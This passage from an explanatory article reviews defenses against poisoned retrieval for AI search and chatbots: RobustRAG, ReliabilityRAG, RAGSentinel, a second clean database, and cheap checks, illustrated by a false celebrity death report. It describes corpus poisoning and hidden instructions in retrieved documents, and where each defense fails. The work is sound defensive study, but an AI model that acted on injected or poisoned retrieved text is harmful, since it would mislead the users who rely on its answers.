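Counting keywords lets the answers "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" support each other. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a bad passage gets one vote no matter how often it repeats its claim.

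The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where the software counts votes. Suppose one of ten passages is bad. If six of the nine genuine passages support Everest and two support K2, a vote for K2 from the bad passage cannot change the result. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of bad ones.

With one bad passage in ten, RobustRAG could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers, whatever the attacker wrote. In simulated attacks, two models gave the attacker's answer at most 15 percent of the time with RobustRAG, compared with 37 to 100 percent without it. RobustRAG could not guarantee correct answers when five passages in ten were bad.

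RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an unprotected system. It had little effect on accuracy for most short questions, but the quality score for biographies written by one model fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2 out of 100, depending on the version. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. A model that reads each passage alone cannot combine a passage that names a company's founder with another that names the founder's school.

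### Finding the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them to choose which documents the model should read. A small model trained to spot contradictions compares every pair of answers. The software looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other, and the main model answers from the whole set. If two sets are equally large, the software picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.

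For example, suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 say that a company's founder is alive, and documents 4 and 5 say that the founder died last week. The largest set without a contradiction is 1, 2 and 3, so the model never receives the other two.

If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, this method would remove every bad document as long as fewer than half were bad. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of keeping a bad document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most one-fifth of the documents are bad and the detector's error rates are low enough.

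These conditions are hard to meet in small searches. With ten documents, two of them bad, the theorem applies only if the detector reports a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25 percent of the time. The detector used in the study was wrong about 9 percent of the time on a standard test. That test counts every kind of error, so the rate of false contradictions may be lower, but the theorem might not apply to a typical search.

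ReliabilityRAG's experimental results were more encouraging. On the Natural Questions benchmark, hidden instructions in the top-ranked of ten documents cut the accuracy of an unprotected GPT-4o-mini system from 66.6 to 31.2 percent. With ReliabilityRAG, the same attack cut accuracy only from 66.0 to 59.6 percent, and accuracy was 65.4 percent when the attacked document ranked last. In a test with a smaller model, the defense raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

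The method's reliance on search rankings is also a weakness. A faster version for 50 documents samples the higher-ranked ones more often. In one test, it kept the attacker's document for 61.4 percent of questions when that document ranked first, but for 0.8 percent when the document ranked last. A vandalized Wikipedia article about a famous person would probably rank near the top.

### Removing the outliers

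Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compared documents by their effect on a separate language model, called the encoder, which turns text into a long list of numbers. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The encoder reads the question alone, which gives a list of numbers h₀.
2. It reads the question again with each document i, which gives hᵢ. The document's effect is the shift δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀.
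3. Software subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic that all the documents share.
4. It finds the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the remaining shifts. A minority of extreme values moves this point much less than it would move an average.
5. It drops documents that are far from the median or from their nearest neighbors, and gives at most half of the documents to the chatbot's model.

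The idea is that documents supporting the same answer push the encoder in a similar direction, while a document supporting a false answer stands out. The attacker can edit a document's wording but has no access to the encoder.

RAGSentinel is mathematically guaranteed to select only honest documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are bad, the honest ones cluster together, and every bad one is far enough from every honest one. An operator cannot check these conditions for a real question without already knowing which documents are bad.

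In tests with one bad document in ten, the attacker's answer came out at most 11 percent of the time across three models, three sets of questions and three kinds of attack. The time per question roughly doubled, to about one second. But the filter also removed useful documents, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B on the multi-step questions in HotpotQA show:

| Defense | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Attack success rate |
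|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 43% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | 55% | 64% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 71% | 67% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 61% | 60% | 6% |

TrustRAG, an earlier defense that also draws on the model's own knowledge, let through more attacks than RAGSentinel but gave more correct answers. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. RobustRAG's higher accuracy under attack, for example, is probably due to chance. Quan and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as competitive, and in one setting it lost no accuracy, but a 15-point loss without any attack is a serious drawback for a system that attackers rarely target.

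### Why a date of death is hard to vote on

These defenses could fail on a false report of a death. If a model were asked when Sam Altman died and given an ordinary biography of him, it would find no date and might answer "I don't know". RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both discard such answers. If the vandalized article were the only document with a date, it could therefore win the vote even if the other nine were honest. Asking "Is Sam Altman alive?" would be safer, because the biographies could then contradict the false report.

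Comparing sources can also lead a system to reject a true report of a death. In the first hour, there may be one accurate report and nine older pages that describe the person as living. A system that takes a majority vote would conclude that the person is alive, and RAGSentinel might drop the new report as an outlier. Software could reduce this risk by counting only documents published after the reported date of death, though there may be few of them at first.

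### A clean second database

The defenses above compare documents after retrieval. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of searching a second database. They tested 432 combinations of settings on questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean database, or two poisoned databases.

Across these combinations, adding a second database lowered attack success by an estimated 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of correct answers by 6.0 points. Poisoning the second database too raised attack success by 6.2 points and cut correct answers by 6.6 points, which canceled the benefit. The clean database helped because its documents pushed the false ones down the ranking.

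The choice of language model mattered almost four times as much as the second database. Attacks succeeded 16.9 percentage points more often against gpt-oss-120b than against Llama 4 Scout, which was also more likely to decline to answer. Retrieving more documents did not help, because raising the number from two to five made the system 9.2 percentage points more likely to retrieve a poisoned one.

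The second database in this study was a copy of the first without the poison, so the results apply best to an attack that reaches one copy of a source but not another. A clean copy of an encyclopedia would still contain the encyclopedia's own mistakes. An independent source might have a larger effect, but the study did not measure this.

### Cheaper checks

A system can catch many false reports without paying for another source. Four simple checks might have helped with Google's panel on August 12:

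| Check | Effect on the false date of death | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds the new date until it has lasted an hour | Real deaths appear late |
| Self-consistency | Notices a dead person with a current job | Real deaths wait if the job title is out of date |
| Dated copy | Shows that the date is new and allows a quick reversal | Storage, and old facts if nobody updates them |
| Declining to answer | Shows no date until another source confirms it | Some true answers go missing |

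A delay makes most sense for changes that do a lot of harm if false and little if late. Wikipedia's volunteers removed the first false report after 42 minutes, so a one-hour hold would have outlasted that report. The software would have to require that the date stay in place for the whole hour, because a single check at the end might come just when another vandal had put the date back. Longer holds catch more false changes. A full day, as researchers proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots, is reasonable for a training dataset but too long for a search engine reporting a celebrity's death.

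Checking a record for internal contradictions is even easier, because the software needs no other data. It could notice a contradiction like the one in Altman's panel, reject a death date earlier than the person's birth, or question one earlier than a recent public appearance. A careful vandal can make the details consistent, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a record is true. Records that fail should usually be checked again rather than rejected automatically.

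A dated copy of the record from August 11 would have shown that the date of death was new, but not whether it was true. The system should not count the copy as another vote, because old copies describe everyone who has just died as living. The operator could use it to restore the earlier version at once, and logs of who received the bad version would show whom to notify. Dated copies also help to reveal circular citation, since they show which page had a claim first.

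Engineers have long built systems that give no answer when their components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose flap controls ran two separately written programs and disconnected if the results differed by too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems could do this safely because the aircraft could land by backup procedures and a train could wait.

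A knowledge panel can safely leave out an unconfirmed date of death. A chatbot has a harder choice, because explaining that one website reports a death and no other source confirms it tells the user about the uncertainty but also repeats the rumor. It would usually be better to say only that it found no confirmed report of a death.

### When a second source is worth its cost

Whether to pay for a second source depends on the harm from a false answer (H), the cost of leaving a question unanswered (D) and the cost of each extra lookup (C). Suppose both sources are wrong with probability p, copy the same origin on a share s of questions, and must agree before the system answers. The second source is worth consulting if

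(1 − s) × p(1 − p) × (H − 2D) > C.

D is doubled because the second source is wrong as often as the first. For every false answer the pair blocks, it also blocks one true answer on average, leaving two questions unanswered. With p = 0.05 and independent sources, H − 2D must be at least 21 times the cost of a lookup. If the sources share an origin half the time, H − 2D must be at least 42 times that cost.

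The Social Security Administration later found errors in about one in 448 of the death records it posted in 2025. If checking each record against a second source cost a dollar and caught every one of these errors, each error prevented would cost about $450, plus the cost of any false alarms. That seems cheap compared with a closed bank account or a lost pension. The check would be better value if it also caught errors the agency never found, and worse value if the second source relied on the same funeral home's report.

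Operators can limit the extra work by checking only the changes that matter most. A search engine could require a second source before it reports that a living person has died, without requiring one for every edit to a biography. News coverage makes a second source easy to find for someone as famous as Altman. For a private person, the second source might have to be a relative or a local registry, and a longer delay may be more practical.

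Some facts have only one origin. The State Department sets the passport fee, and every other website that lists it has copied it directly or indirectly. For such facts, s in the formula is 1 and the left side is zero, so adding another copy is never worthwhile. Keeping a date-stamped copy and checking that the page is current would do more good.
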